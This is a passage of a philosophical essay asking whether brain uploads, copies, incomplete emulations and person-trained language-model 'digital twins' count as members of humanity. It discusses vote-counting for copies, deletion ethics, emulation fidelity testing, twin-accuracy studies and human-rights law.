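The species view excludes uploads because they are not organisms, but it can apply the same reasoning to living duplicates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a machine that scans whoever steps into one box and assembles a perfect duplicate in another. If Mara used it, two women would climb out, each sure she was the one who had climbed in. A species theorist who requires only a living human body would count both as human. One who requires material descent would have the same trouble with the duplicate as with the girl grown from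 a stored genome.

That reasoning doesn't work for the view that Mara carries her human status into the computer, because on this view the upload is human only if it is Mara. In case (c), Mara is still in the room, so the copy isn't her and the view gives it no human status. In a double upload, the non-branching rule implies that neither copy is Mara, so both lack the status that either would have had alone. Human status would then be alarmingly easy to remove. A company that wanted to delete Mara's upload could start a second copy first, and on this view it would then be deleting a being with no human past.

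Case (a) is safer, since Olson concedes that a branching case is much harder to construct for gradual replacement. But once Mara's brain is electronic, engineers could copy it like any other program.

Defenders could say that status follows psychological continuity, whether or not identity does, so every copy would inherit Mara's status. This is probably their best option, but it gives up the idea that Mara simply keeps what she had. It amounts to the descent view, because her status now passes to other individuals by a process that engineers can repeat.

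### Counting votes

If copies are human, a democracy has to decide how to count them. In *3. Uploading*, Dearnaley proposes counting by original biological individual. After a destructive scan, the upload inherits that person's vote and human rights. If the upload then duplicates itself, or if a scan leaves the original alive, the copies and any surviving original share one vote, one set of rights and one unit of moral worth. Dearnaley leaves open how to divide these. He would apply the same rule to accurate trained simulations of a person as to uploads made from brain scans.

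He argues that uploads would want what human beings want and would resent being second-class citizens, so a society must either prevent uploading or give uploads rights. He thinks our sense of fairness works only among beings that we can count and that care about the same things we do. Uploads already care about the same things, and his rule is meant to make them countable.

Suppose that a town has 900 voters besides Mara, and that she makes 1,000 copies of herself just before a referendum.

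| Rule | Votes in the town | Votes held by Mara and her copies | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A full vote each | 1,901 | 1,001 | 52.7% |
| One shared vote | 901 | 1, or 1/1,001 each | 0.1% |
| A vote for the original only | 901 | 1, which is Mara's | 0.1% |

If everyone has a full vote, Mara and her copies win whenever they agree, and 900 copies would have been enough. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that if people could manufacture loyal voters in bulk, a democracy would have to change its rule of one vote each or restrict the creation of such voters.

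Giving the vote to the original alone protects the other 900 voters, but it leaves more than half of the town's residents without a vote. It also requires the town to know who the original is. After a destructive scan there may be no original left, and after a trip through the duplicating machine even the two women might not know which of them is the original. Dearnaley's rule has the advantage of not requiring the town to identify the original.

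Sharing one vote seems fair on the day of the scan, when the copies agree about nearly everything, but less fair after thirty years, when some have changed their politics and none has seen Mara for decades. Each copy would have a thousandth of a vote because of something that happened before it existed, while a neighbour's ten children would have ten votes. Children differ from new copies because they take eighteen years to grow up and don't reliably vote like their parents. That difference shrinks the longer a copy lives apart from the others, so the town could give each copy a full vote after about eighteen years. A billionaire could still make many copies and wait for them to qualify, so the town would probably need to limit copying as well.

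Bostrom and Shulman suggest that the ease of copying digital minds may justify special rules on their reproduction. To remove the incentive for illegal mass-replication, they would also consider limiting the political power of the resulting copies, even though these have the same moral status as similar minds created lawfully. One objection is that the copies themselves have broken no law. Legislators once barred illegitimate children from inheriting, partly to discourage births outside marriage, and most people now think this was unjust to the children. A temporary restriction on voting would be easier to defend, because without one the copies would immediately outvote the other residents.

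Copies might also hold some rights and responsibilities jointly, and Bostrom and Shulman give intellectual property and reputation as examples. They point out that we hold people responsible for what they did long ago, and that two copies may be more closely related to each other than a person is to her distant past self. If Mara wrote a novel and took on debts before the scan, her copies might share both the royalties and the debts. But if one copy robbed a bank a year after the scan, only that copy would have committed the robbery.

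### Protection against harm

Dearnaley's rule is much less plausible for moral worth and rights against harm than for votes. A vote is a share of power over other people, so every extra vote given to Mara's copies reduces the share held by the other 900 voters. Protection against torture isn't divided into shares, so the neighbours lose none of theirs when one more being has it.

If one of Mara's copies is tormented, that copy also feels all of the pain, not a thousandth of it. But if Mara and her copies shared one unit of moral worth, tormenting all 1,001 of them would be no worse than tormenting one neighbour. Bostrom and Shulman hold that, other things being equal, two runs of the same program produce twice as much conscious experience as one. Their ontogeny principle also gives a copy the same moral status as an exactly similar mind that nobody has copied.

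If copies shared one person's moral worth, a thief who stole Mara's scan and ran 999 copies would weaken her own protection by cutting her moral worth to a thousandth. Dearnaley could avoid this by restricting his rule to votes and similar powers. His argument from fairness supports no more than that, because giving every copy full protection against torture wouldn't let anyone outvote the neighbours.

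Claims to public money fall between votes and protection against harm. If the town pays a basic income, a thousandth of a payment won't keep a copy running, but paying every copy in full would more than double the cost. Bostrom and Shulman say maintaining a universal safety net would require regulating reproduction in the short run rather than the very long run. This is a good reason to limit copying in advance, so that the town doesn't have to divide the claims of people who already exist.

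The copies may need protection more than anyone else. Bostrom and Shulman worry that if employers want compliant workers, one unusually compliant individual could make so many copies of itself that they form an enormous exploited underclass. Every copy might consent to its treatment, so they don't think consent is always enough to protect the copies.

### Deleting one copy among many

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thinks a being that can be copied exactly may have a different standing when it comes to deletion. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), he imagines a climber who makes backups of themselves before a dangerous trip, returns safely and finds the backups an expensive nuisance. He asks whether destroying them would be murder, suicide or neither.

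He opposes any irreversible destruction of knowledge, thoughts or perspectives, except possibly by their owner. He thinks such destruction is worse the more valuable the thing is, the longer it took to create and the harder it is to replace. So he thinks courts should treat deleting the last copy of an emulation as murder. If other copies exist, someone can restore the deleted one, and deleting it is at worst like damaging property. He sees it as a great advantage that people can apply this rule without finding out whether emulations are conscious.

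Aaronson suspects that living brains may be different. According to the No-Cloning Theorem in quantum mechanics, no procedure can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state. If what makes Mara the individual she is depends on such states, nobody could ever back her up. She would then have stronger protection than a copied emulation because she was irreplaceable, not because she was made of flesh. But Aaronson presents this only as a possibility, and if it is false and a hospital has an exact scan of Mara on file, his principle seems to imply that shooting her would be like damaging property, which very few people would accept.

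His principle also protects copies more than his verdict on them suggests. A copy that has been running for a week has memories that no backup contains, and after five years it has many more. Deleting it would destroy something irreplaceable even if a thousand other copies of Mara existed. The comparison with property fits best when the copy is a stored file that has never run.

In a later talk, *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*, Aaronson raises a difficulty for this approach. He asks what it would mean to murder an AI with thousands of copies on various servers, and how the answer could depend on whether a printout exists in a closet on the other side of the world. He uses this to contrast AIs with human beings, whose murder clearly means something. But it can equally be a reason to doubt that the existence of other copies should decide whether deleting one is murder. If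 each running copy is a member of humanity, deleting one kills a human being however many remain, just as killing one twin is murder even if the other is alive.

### The value of identical lives

Two copies that have identical experiences at the same time are a harder case, since stopping one would destroy no unique memory. To consider whether the second life adds anything, the physicist Adrian Kent, in *Replication Ethics* (2019), imagines Alice and other 21-year-olds dying of a disease that has spared their brains. Engineers can scan them and run the rest of their lives in sealed simulated worlds that have no effect on anyone outside. They can run *N* different people once each, or run Alice *N* times with exactly the same experiences. Kent finds no good reason to care whether the lives run at the same time or one after another.

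If each life has value *V*, both options are worth *NV*. Running Alice *N* times would be cheaper, because it needs only one scan, so simple addition favours it. But Kent finds it hard to escape the intuition that a billion identical Alices would be a less good thing to create than a billion different people. He distinguishes two claims:

- Replication inferiority: *N* runs of Alice's life are worth less than *N* different lives.
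- Replication futility: *N* runs of Alice's life are worth no more than one.

Giving Alice *N* lives and Bob none seems unfair even if each run benefits her, which lends some support to the weaker claim. The stronger claim may follow if consciousness depends only on how information is processed, because the number of machines doing the same processing might then make no difference to the experience. Kent adds that the machines are hard even to count, since one could imagine splitting every wire in a computer lengthwise and describing the result as several computers running in parallel. Bostrom and Shulman claim that two runs produce twice the experience, which conflicts with this argument for futility, but one could accept their claim and still think the repetition had no value.

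Kent also reads Parfit as leaning towards futility. Parfit mentions that division would double the years he has left, but still judges it only about as good as ordinary survival.

The idea that repeating a life adds nothing is much harder to believe when the life is miserable. If repeating a happy life adds nothing good, repeating a miserable one should add nothing bad, and a company that ran the same hour of agony a thousand times would do no more wrong than if it had run it once. The intuition about the billion Alices may therefore be about how variety makes a world more interesting, rather than about what anyone owes each Alice. Kent's example also concerns which lives to start. Even if a second Alice was not worth creating, it doesn't follow that anyone may switch her off halfway through her life.

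Small differences between the copies would not change Kent's conclusions much. If one run differs from another only because a spot in Alice's visual field is briefly the wrong shade, the two lives together should be worth almost exactly as much as two identical lives. So anyone who accepts futility for identical lives has to say how different two lives must be before both count fully.

Kent sees a danger in that question, because someone could use the same reasoning to claim that members of a disfavoured group are too alike to count separately. He suggests that any sensible measure may have to rate every pair of human beings now alive as infinitely different. Mara's copies would start out identical, and it is unclear how long they would have to live apart before they counted as infinitely different under such a measure.

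## Incomplete uploads and models trained to copy a person

Most of the copies of Mara considered so far have been complete. But early scans would probably miss a good deal, and a company could train a model on her letters without scanning her brain at all. If a complete upload could be a member of humanity, we need to know how much of her a copy could lack and still be a member.

### What varies between the cases

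Mara's successors differ in how much of her they copy, in the causal route from her to them, and in whether they have experiences.

| | (a) Neurons replaced one by one | (d) Incomplete scan | (e) Model trained on her letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much of her it copies | Everything her neurons did, if the parts work | Whatever the scanner captured | Some of what she said and wrote |
| Causal route | Each part takes over from a living neuron | The structure of her brain, with other people's brains filling the gaps | Records of her behaviour, added to a model that learned from other people's writing |
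| Experiences | Likely, if Chalmers is right about gradual replacement | Possible, if emulations can be conscious and enough of this one works | Unknown |

Consciousness and close resemblance to the original person can occur separately. An emulation could copy all of Mara and feel nothing, and a conscious machine might have only a few of her habits.

Cases (d) and (e) are alike in that other people supply whatever Mara doesn't. In case (d), engineers fill the gaps in her scan with averages from other brains. In case (e), other people supply almost everything, since the language model could already argue, joke and write a condolence letter before it processed any of her words.

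"How much of her" is also ambiguous, because it could mean how much of Mara in particular or how much of a human mind. Mara's neighbour has none of her memories and is completely human. An emulation with well-filled gaps might have little of Mara but a whole human mind, while a device that stored all her memories but couldn't think would have a lot of Mara and hardly any mind. Membership in humanity seems to depend on how much of a human mind the successor has. How much of Mara it has matters more for whether it is her and how her daughter should feel about it.

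### A person who is partly electronic

Suppose the surgeons in case (a) stop after replacing half of Mara's neurons with electronics, and she goes home and rings her daughter. Hardly anyone would doubt that she is human. On the species view, she counts as human because her body is alive. Lee and George could also count her as human, because she still has half of a living brain even if the electronics are not part of her.

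Now suppose surgeons have to remove the electronics because they are a fire risk, which leaves Mara with severe brain damage. A company buys the electronic half, fills in the missing half with averages from other people, and runs the result on a computer. Mara and the emulation each have about half of what she had before the surgery, but she is certainly human and it is doubtful whether the emulation is. So the test for membership in humanity can't be how much of the original person remains.

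Mara differs from the emulation in that she only has to remain a member of humanity, while it has to become one. Strokes and head injuries don't end anyone's membership, however much they destroy. But a being that was never a member doesn't become one by containing a small piece of a member. If it did, a security camera that used Mara's ability to recognise faces would be human.

### An emulation with filled-in gaps

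The most promising rule for how an emulation could acquire membership was that membership passes from a human being to any complete copy of their mind. Read strictly, the rule excludes case (d), which isn't a complete copy of anyone's mind. This seems too strict, since a child is a member of humanity despite getting genes from two parents and being a complete copy of neither. If 70% of an emulation comes from Mara and the rest from volunteers, all its sources are human, and if it works, it has a whole human mind. A defender of descent could therefore require that the organisation of the whole mind come from human minds, whether one or several. Bradley and Saad's Emma, who has thousands of sources, might then also qualify once she worked.

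Nobody knows whether an average of many brains would work. It might be like an average of many faces, which still looks like a face, or like an average of many sentences, which isn't a sentence. Memories are the most likely to be lost. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, point out that the reconstruction of a fruit fly larva's brain probably missed some synapses. Neuroscientists think memories depend on synapses, so similar errors in a human scan could erase or distort memories, much as amnesia does.

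An amnesiac is as human as anyone else, so missing memories need not count against the emulation's membership in humanity. Unlike amnesia, patching might give the emulation a fear of dogs that came from the volunteers, which it sincerely believes it has always had. The emulation would then be less like Mara, but it would still resemble a human being just as much, since plenty of people who fear dogs are wrong about why.

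### Testing an emulation's fidelity

Engineers would want to know how much of Mara they had captured. Linssen and Koene define fidelity as how closely an emulation's characteristics match those of the real person. They don't think any one level of detail is correct. Every choice trades accuracy against the resources required. Halving the time step at which the computer updates the neurons, for example, typically doubles the computation. Linssen and Koene therefore propose guiding these choices with tests of both the network and the behaviour.

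Tests of the network would measure how often neurons fire, how the intervals between firings vary, how closely the activity of different neurons is correlated, and how the whole network responds to a stimulus. These tests can reveal faults in the simulation itself. For example, if the time step is too large, neurons fire in sync in a way that real ones don't, and the effect gradually disappears as the step gets smaller.

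Tests of behaviour would cover memory, attention, planning, language and movement, mostly with tasks that psychologists already use. In the N-back task, someone watches a series of letters and responds whenever the current letter matches the one N places earlier. In the Stroop test, someone sees the word "red" in green ink and has to name the colour of the ink. Testers could also ask about events that only Mara would remember, or check that the emulation can still do her old job. The aim is for the emulation's results to match Mara's, even where hers were poor, so if Mara was dyslexic, the emulation should be too.

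Getting Mara's scores would require testing her before the scan. This is easy enough for the Stroop test but much harder for the network, since recording every neuron in a living brain may never be possible. Linssen and Koene mention comparison with a typical brain instead, but this would be misleading in case (d), because the patches come from averages and would score best exactly where they had replaced what was peculiar to Mara.

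There is also no agreed set of tests or pass mark. Linssen and Koene call even a comprehensive set "necessary, but not sufficient" for assessing fidelity. They expect people's personalities and goals to change after uploading anyway, so they suggest running a first round of tests immediately.

Passing the behavioural tests would show that the emulation did what Mara did on those tasks. Passing the network tests as well would be evidence that it did so in the same way, which matters for how it would behave in untested situations. Linssen and Koene compare forecasting the weather from statistics about previous days with forecasting it from a simulation of air currents. Both methods may predict tomorrow's weather correctly, but Linssen and Koene would expect the simulation to cope better with unfamiliar conditions.

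Neither result would settle whether the emulation was conscious. Failure also would not show that it wasn't human, because Mara herself would fail the tests if she developed dementia, and a newborn could not take them.

### Thresholds and degrees

Fidelity and psychological continuity both come in degrees. In *Persons and their Digital Replicas*, Karpus and Strasser (2025) imagine teleporters that make small mistakes. One misplaced group of neurons might change a traveller's favourite ice cream, and more mistakes might turn an astrophysicist into a flat-earther. Like Parfit, they think no single brain cell could mark the point at which the traveller becomes someone else. They conclude that a person can continue in a replica to varying degrees, and that even a crude replica might contain a "sliver" of someone's personhood.

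This could be right about being the same person, but it doesn't imply that being human comes in degrees. The astrophysicist, the flat-earther and everybody in between are equally human, even though continuity with the original traveller keeps falling along the series.

A better test is to start with a complete, working emulation of Mara and delete functions until only face recognition is left. Somewhere along the way it stops being a member of humanity, probably at no exact point. One explanation is that the boundary is vague, but everything clearly inside it is equally human. Similarly, nobody can say exactly where a mountain ends, but a climber at the summit is no more on the mountain than one halfway up. The other explanation is that membership comes in degrees, so something could be 60% human and have 60% of human standing.

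If human standing came in degrees, people with cheap emulations would have weaker protection. Linssen and Koene expect companies to sell emulations at different prices, and they worry that people who can afford only the cheaper ones would live with mental impairments. They suggest laws on minimum fidelity, as a kind of human right for emulations, and clear liability for companies whose emulations are defective. Those proposals make most sense if the buyer of a cheap emulation has full human standing and has suffered a harm. If standing rose with fidelity, the company could argue that it owed her less than its richer customers because she was less human.

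An abilities-based view does give some beings less than full status, but an emulation's percentage of humanity would not be the reason.

If the boundary is vague, there may be no fact about whether some emulations are human, but their makers still have to decide how to treat them. Keeping a borderline emulation paused takes some storage, whereas deleting it might be much like killing someone. That is a reason to set a low threshold for protection, at least while such emulations are few.

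### How well trained models match people

Person-trained models, which researchers often call digital twins, have had more testing than any emulation because they already exist. In the best-known early study, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. They then gave each transcript to a language model and asked it to answer surveys as that person would.

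The study became famous for a figure of 85%. The researchers calculated it by dividing the twins' accuracy on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, by people's accuracy in reproducing their own answers two weeks later. This sensibly allows for human inconsistency, but the figure is easy to misread as meaning that the model captured 85% of a person.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, ran a broader test. They built twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions on topics including personality, abilities and economic preferences. They then invited the same people back for 19 new studies, on subjects from hiring algorithms to luxury goods, and compared 1,784 people with their twins on 164 outcomes. They scored accuracy by how close the twin's answer was to the person's, so a twin that chose 6 on a seven-point scale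 when the person chose 5 scored 0.833. They also measured how well the twins' answers tracked differences between people.

| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The full twins' accuracy of 0.748 was only slightly higher than the 0.734 of a model given no information about anyone. It was also not significantly higher than that of models given only details such as age, sex, income and political party. The full twins tracked individual differences better, but the correlation was only about 0.2, which Peng and colleagues compare to that between height and intelligence. The researchers also found that the twins relied on stereotypes, represented some groups better than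 others and behaved more rationally than people do.

Park and colleagues have since revised their study, using Claude Opus 5.5 as the main model and adding twins that were also given people's survey answers. They left out survey questions too close to the ones they were testing. The table shows how often each method picked a person's actual answer on 150 questions from the General Social Survey.

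| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| Giving everyone the most common answer | 59.3% |
| Language model with demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Language model with the interview | 69.4% |
| Decision trees with demographic facts and other survey answers | 72.6% |
| Language model with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| Smaller language model with the same information, also trained on other participants' answers | 75.2% |
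| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% |

The 72.8% model now scores 92% by the ratio that produced the 85% headline figure. But giving everyone the most common answer scores 75% on the same scale, so the effective baseline is well above zero.

These twins are a good deal more individual than the ones Peng and colleagues tested. They agreed with the real person 73% of the time, but with a model that knew nothing about the person only 64%. A model given only demographic facts agreed more with the uninformed model than with the person. A stronger model may explain part of the improvement. The questions were also closer to the kind of information the twins had, whereas Peng and colleagues tried their twins on many unfamiliar tasks.

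The twins did well on personality too. Their scores on five major traits correlated at 0.86 with people's own, compared with 0.95 when people took the test again. But the extra information didn't help with games in which people could share or keep real money. The twins' average error was 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1. Predicting that everybody would make the average choice gave an error of 0.28, while people retaking the games differed from their earlier choices by 0.21.

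Other studies measure how a person's answers fit together. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) tests four language models, each given seven kinds of input, against people's own answers to a 44-item personality questionnaire. It also checks whether the items form the same clusters in the twins' answers as in people's. Park and colleagues found that their twins were too coherent, with fewer odd combinations of opinions than real people have. The average correlation between pairs of survey questions was 0.12 in people and 0.21 in the best-informed prompted twins.

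### What matching answers can show

The decision trees in that table did as well as the best prompted twin. Decision trees are a statistical method that splits people into groups by their answers to some questions in order to predict their answers to others. These trees also used other participants' answers to the questions they were predicting. Nobody thinks a set of decision trees shares a mind with the person it predicts, so a score of about 73% can't by itself show that the language model does.

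The twins also reach their answers differently from the people they copy. Park and colleagues describe a participant who mentions being a student. The model infers that a full-time student probably has no job, and therefore that the participant has no supervisor at work. The participant would answer the same question by thinking about her own life. Annoni, Battisti and Marchegiani (2026), in *Personalised LLMs and the risks of the digital twin metaphor*, give a similar example about Parfit, who loved photography. A model might infer that he enjoyed taking photographs from the fact that many men like him do, when he might have come to love it through trips to Venice. They argue that a true twin would have to give the right answers for the right reasons.

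Much of the twins' accuracy also requires little information about the person. When Park and colleagues randomly deleted 80% of each interview, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. This is useful for survey research, but it suggests that the questions are mostly about things that a few facts can predict, so Mara's memory of her wedding could disappear completely without changing any of the answers.

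Mismatches are more informative than matches. If a supposedly complete upload of Mara matched her survey answers no better than a model given only her age and politics, something would have gone badly wrong with the scan.

### The debate about digital doppelgängers

Even if a trained model doesn't share Mara's mind, it may carry on part of her life in some sense. Iglesias, Earp and colleagues (*Digital Doppelgängers and Lifespan Extension*, 2024) consider whether a model fine-tuned on someone's words could provide some of what people want from a longer life. They assume that current and near-future language models have no experiences. On that assumption, such a model can't give anyone more experiences, but they think it could preserve a legacy and parts of a relationship.

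Iglesias and colleagues' main example is a novelist who learns that she has Alzheimer's disease after writing 80% of her last book. She trains a model on everything she has written and leaves it an outline of the ending. After her death, her husband runs the model, and it finishes the book in a way she would have approved of. They think it is right to say that she finished the novel through her doppelgänger.

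They distinguish three relations a person might have to a later being. In Relation B, the same brain goes on working. Relation R is psychological continuity as Parfit understood it. In Relation D, the later being reproduces the person's memories, beliefs and character but has no experiences. They suggest that we have most reason to care about our own future under Relation B and least under Relation D. But they say that all three "admit of degrees", so a very good doppelgänger might matter more to the novelist than her weak continuity with herself in the last stage of her illness. She could reasonably spend her remaining good months training the doppelgänger.

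This may be a fair account of what the novelist has reason to want. It also shows why likeness to a person is a poor measure of membership in humanity. Near the end, the woman in the care home can't remember her characters' names, and the doppelgänger is writing their dialogue. The doppelgänger is now much more like the novelist in her prime than the woman is, but that doesn't make it the more human of the two. A literary executor who finished the book from her notes would also carry out her wishes without being her.

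Iglesias and colleagues mention that relationships might also be a basis for personhood. People who care for patients in a permanent vegetative state sometimes keep treating them as persons, and the patients may remain persons in some sense through that relationship. Perhaps a widower who talks to his wife's doppelgänger every evening makes it a person in the same way. But the patient would be a member of humanity even without the carers, whereas the doppelgänger's only claim to membership would be its relationship with the widower.

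The published replies mostly discuss whether people should make doppelgängers. Zohny (2025), in *The Specter of Corporate Necromancy*, argues that a company could alter a doppelgänger indefinitely, making it advertise products or defend opinions the dead person hated. An advertisement has already shown the dead film star Fred Astaire dancing with a vacuum cleaner. Creating a doppelgänger could therefore be worse than leaving none. Zohny describes this as a possible harm to the dead person, as we would describe defacing her portrait. If the doppelgänger were itself a human being, it would be the first victim.

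D'Alessandro, Ford and Yankoski, in *I Contain Multitudes*, expect one person to have several such models. A family might keep one that tracks birthdays, a museum might use one that gives interviews, and an employer might use one that continues a project and has no information about the family. The paper asks which of these "personlike fragments" would be most us. It would be very strange if each were a separate member of humanity, especially since the employer could make another from a different folder of documents. Hurshman, Voinea and a large group of colleagues, including Earp and D'Alessandro, have since described such models more modestly. Their *Ethics of 'digital duplicates' or AI simulations of real people* (2026) says that the models can reproduce "aspects or signs" of a person's psychology, and recommends treating them as tools for particular contexts.

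Some replies raise more basic doubts. *Digital Doppelgängers Cannot Be Ethically Created* (2025) rejects the whole project, and *The Authenticity Requirement* (2025) argues that using digital twins to secure a legacy or a relationship can defeat its own purpose. In *Digital Doppelgängers: They Will Matter When Conscious*, Lazaridis (2025) argues that consciousness would determine whether a doppelgänger matters for its own sake. This is a good answer to that question, but it doesn't establish whether a doppelgänger would be human, because an alien could be conscious too.

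### Whether a good enough simulation is an upload

Dearnaley goes further than anyone in that debate by counting a sufficiently accurate trained model as an upload in *3. Uploading*. Developers might train an ordinary transformer, the design behind today's language models, on people in general and then tune it to one individual with up to petabytes of data. He thinks the technical details hardly matter because the result would talk, have goals and resent second-class treatment as much as any other upload.

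Case (e) falls far short of this standard, since all of Mara's letters would probably fit into a few megabytes. Dearnaley could agree that the letters are not enough, but it is harder to say whether greater accuracy alone could turn a simulation of Mara into an upload.

A thorough biography may contain more information about Mara than her letters do, and its contents depend causally on her life. Karpus and Strasser suggest that a book can pass slivers of its author on to readers who adopt her beliefs. But the biography is plainly not human, and Dearnaley can easily exclude it because it has no goals and can't talk. If a company gives the biography to a language model and asks it to answer as Mara, though, the result talks and seems to have goals. Everything except the facts about Mara comes from the model, including most of whatever standing the result has.

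A skilled impersonator poses a different problem for Dearnaley. Suppose an actress studies Mara for ten years, until Mara's friends can't tell them apart on the phone. The actress would pass what Iglesias and colleagues call a "Personalized Turing Test", which a copy passes if people can't distinguish its words from the original's. But her performance doesn't create a second human being. When she complains of loneliness as Mara, she may be quite happy herself. Annoni and colleagues compare personalised models to actors for much the same reason. A model's complaints about being a second-class citizen are therefore weak evidence that anyone minds.

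Researchers have tried a version of this test on a real person. A group including Strasser trained GPT-3, an early language model, on the writings of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, with his consent. They asked Dennett ten questions and collected four answers to each from the model. Karpus and Strasser report that even experts found it difficult to tell which answers were his, and that people without a background in philosophy did no better than chance. Annoni and colleagues emphasise that the experts and readers of a philosophy blog could still tell the difference reliably. A current model might well fool those groups too. The researchers had agreed with Dennett that the model would not outlive him, which would have been an agreement to kill someone if passing the test made a model human. They deleted the model after he died.

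Dearnaley's best reply is that the actress has a life of her own when she puts down the telephone, while a model permanently tuned to one person might not. The comparison is weaker in that case, but it is still unclear whether such a model would remember and fear things or only predict what someone who did would say.

Today's digital twins don't qualify as members of humanity, because one model can play thousands of people equally well. Park and colleagues used the same model for all 1,052 participants and changed only the prompt, which contained an interview averaging about 6,500 words. It makes more sense to say that one model imitated 1,052 people than that the study created 1,052 human beings and ended each one when it moved on, which would follow if every accurate imitation were a member of humanity.

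One computer might also run a thousand uploads in turn, but each upload would contain the organisation of a whole mind, and the computer would only do the arithmetic. A prompt supplies some facts and opinions, and the model does the thinking. Human brains are also much alike, so the part that makes someone an individual might be fairly small. But a lifetime of learning has changed the connections in Mara's brain, while a prompt doesn't change the model's network.

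Fine-tuning does change the network, so Dearnaley's proposal partly escapes this objection. He also imagines a model accurate enough to match some of the detailed firing of a person's neurons. To make one, developers would probably need records of Mara's brain as well as her behaviour, and the model might begin to pass the network tests that Linssen and Koene propose for emulations. If researchers looked inside it and found the organisation of her mind, it would be odd to deny that it was an upload just because it was made by training rather than from a microscope scan of her brain.

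The causal route from person to copy therefore matters mainly because it limits how much information about the person reaches the copy. A good enough scan could record how Mara's mind works, but her letters contain too little information to show this, however well a model imitates them.

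## How law and public opinion classify uploads and copies

The accounts of humanity considered so far are based on facts about an upload, such as its body, origin or abilities. On the recognition view, membership also depends on whether existing members accept a newcomer as one of them. If this view is right, laws and public attitudes help determine whether Mara's upload is human, as well as predicting how people would treat it.

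### Membership by recognition

Recognition creates some kinds of standing. Mara's citizenship depends on what states have decided, so examining her body would not reveal it. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) proposes treating personhood similarly, as a "flexible bundle" of rights and responsibilities that societies confer, often to solve practical problems. A society could split the bundle, perhaps protecting Mara's upload against deletion without giving it a vote. The paper is about personhood, but a defender of the recognition view can say something similar about being human.

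The best case for letting people's treatment of a being decide whether it belongs to humanity comes from borderline beings. Even where the boundary of humanity is vague, the people around a half-complete emulation have to decide whether to name it, hold it to its promises and mourn it if someone deletes it. If they have treated it as a neighbour for fifty years, it seems pedantic to deny that it is a member of humanity.

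One objection to the view that recognition makes people human is that people have often refused to recognise other human beings. Forrest, in an essay for the Yale Law Journal's Forum, calls personhood "a mutable characteristic" and points out that gender and race have influenced who has it. Enslaved people were human all along, and the slaveholders who refused to recognise them were mistaken. If recognition made people human, the slaveholders would have made no mistake, and the people they enslaved would have been less than human until attitudes changed.

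A defender of the view that recognition makes someone a member of humanity could say that what counts is the recognition people *ought* to give. But membership would then depend on the reasons for giving it, which are again species, natures, descent and abilities. A better claim is that recognition settles only the cases these other facts leave open. An incomplete emulation's humanity might be open in this way, though an enslaved woman's never was. Even this narrower claim needs some care, since slaveholders also presented the humanity of the people they enslaved as an open question.

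Past wrongful exclusions are a good reason to examine uploads' claim to membership carefully, but they don't show that the claim is true. *Tool or Colleague?*, an essay against personhood for AI, observes that people make the same kind of argument for corporations, fetuses, animals and trees, each time presenting legal rights as the next step in a long expansion. People can also make the opposite mistake and grant recognition too widely. Stein (2024), in *The Personhood Conferral Problem*, warns that mishandling the social status of AI systems could damage human psychology and culture, and wants to protect the developing personhood of the young.

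### The "human family" in human rights law

The preamble to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) says that freedom, justice and peace are founded on recognition of the "inherent dignity" and equal rights of "all members of the human family". This wording counts against a strong recognition view, because inherent dignity is something people already have when others recognise it. Article 6 similarly gives everyone a right to recognition as a person before the law, so whoever "everyone" includes must have that right before any court recognises them.

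The Declaration doesn't define the human family. A lawyer for Mara's upload could point out that families grow by adoption as well as by birth, and that Article 1 describes human beings as "endowed with reason and conscience", which fits a lucid upload very well. But the same article also says human beings are "born free and equal", and the upload wasn't born. Neither phrase is strong evidence, since the drafters were thinking about the victims of war and genocide and had no reason to consider copied brains.

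UNESCO's Universal Declaration on the Human Genome and Human Rights (1997) connects the human family to biology. Under its first article, the human genome "underlies the fundamental unity of all members of the human family". Mara's upload has no genome, except perhaps one stored as data. But the article describes the genome as what unites the family's members, not as a test of membership. HeLa cells have a human genome and clearly don't belong to the family. Under the second article, human dignity makes it imperative not to reduce individuals to their genetic characteristics. That article was meant to stop people from treating anyone as inferior because of their genes, so it would be odd to use the declaration to exclude someone for having none. Still, the 1948 text would help the upload's lawyer more.

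Under 1 U.S.C. § 8, the words "person", "human being", "child" and "individual" in United States federal statutes "shall include every infant member of the species homo sapiens who is born alive". Congress passed this in 2002 to make sure that newborns counted, however premature or ill. Because the verb is "include", the section doesn't exclude anyone, so it doesn't settle whether uploads count. It does show that when legislators wanted to leave no human being out, they named the species and required no particular abilities.

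The sociologist Steve Fuller thinks this reliance on species was a choice, and not the best one. In *Political and Legal Prolegomena to an Extended Republic of Humanity, or Transhumanity*, he argues that the rights of the American and French revolutions were civil rights, which people had to earn by showing competence, usually in managing property. The 1948 Declaration gave similar rights to every member of *Homo sapiens* simply for being one. Fuller calls this an "explicitly heredity-based definition of 'humanity'". He probably overstates the Declaration's wording, since the word "species" doesn't appear in it, but he fairly describes how people have applied it.

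Fuller would replace human rights with "human citizenship", which beings of any material could earn. He compares this to an open-door immigration policy. The society that candidates wanted to join would set tests they must pass. These would be modelled on Alan Turing's test, in which a questioner judges answers without knowing who or what gave them. Privacy rules would let the examiners see a candidate's track record but not what it was made of. The society would also help promising candidates reach the standard, as compulsory schooling does for children. It might admit them in stages, as the European Union admits new member states.

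A lucid upload would do well under this scheme, because it could discuss its rights and duties with the examiners, who would not be allowed to ask about its silicon hardware. But a model trained on Mara's letters might also do well. Fuller's own example is BINA48, a talking robotic head modelled on the wife of Martine Rothblatt, the futurist who proposed mindclones. Fuller found its conversation insightful but rambling. As the skilled impersonator showed, however, good conversation is weak evidence that there is anyone to admit.

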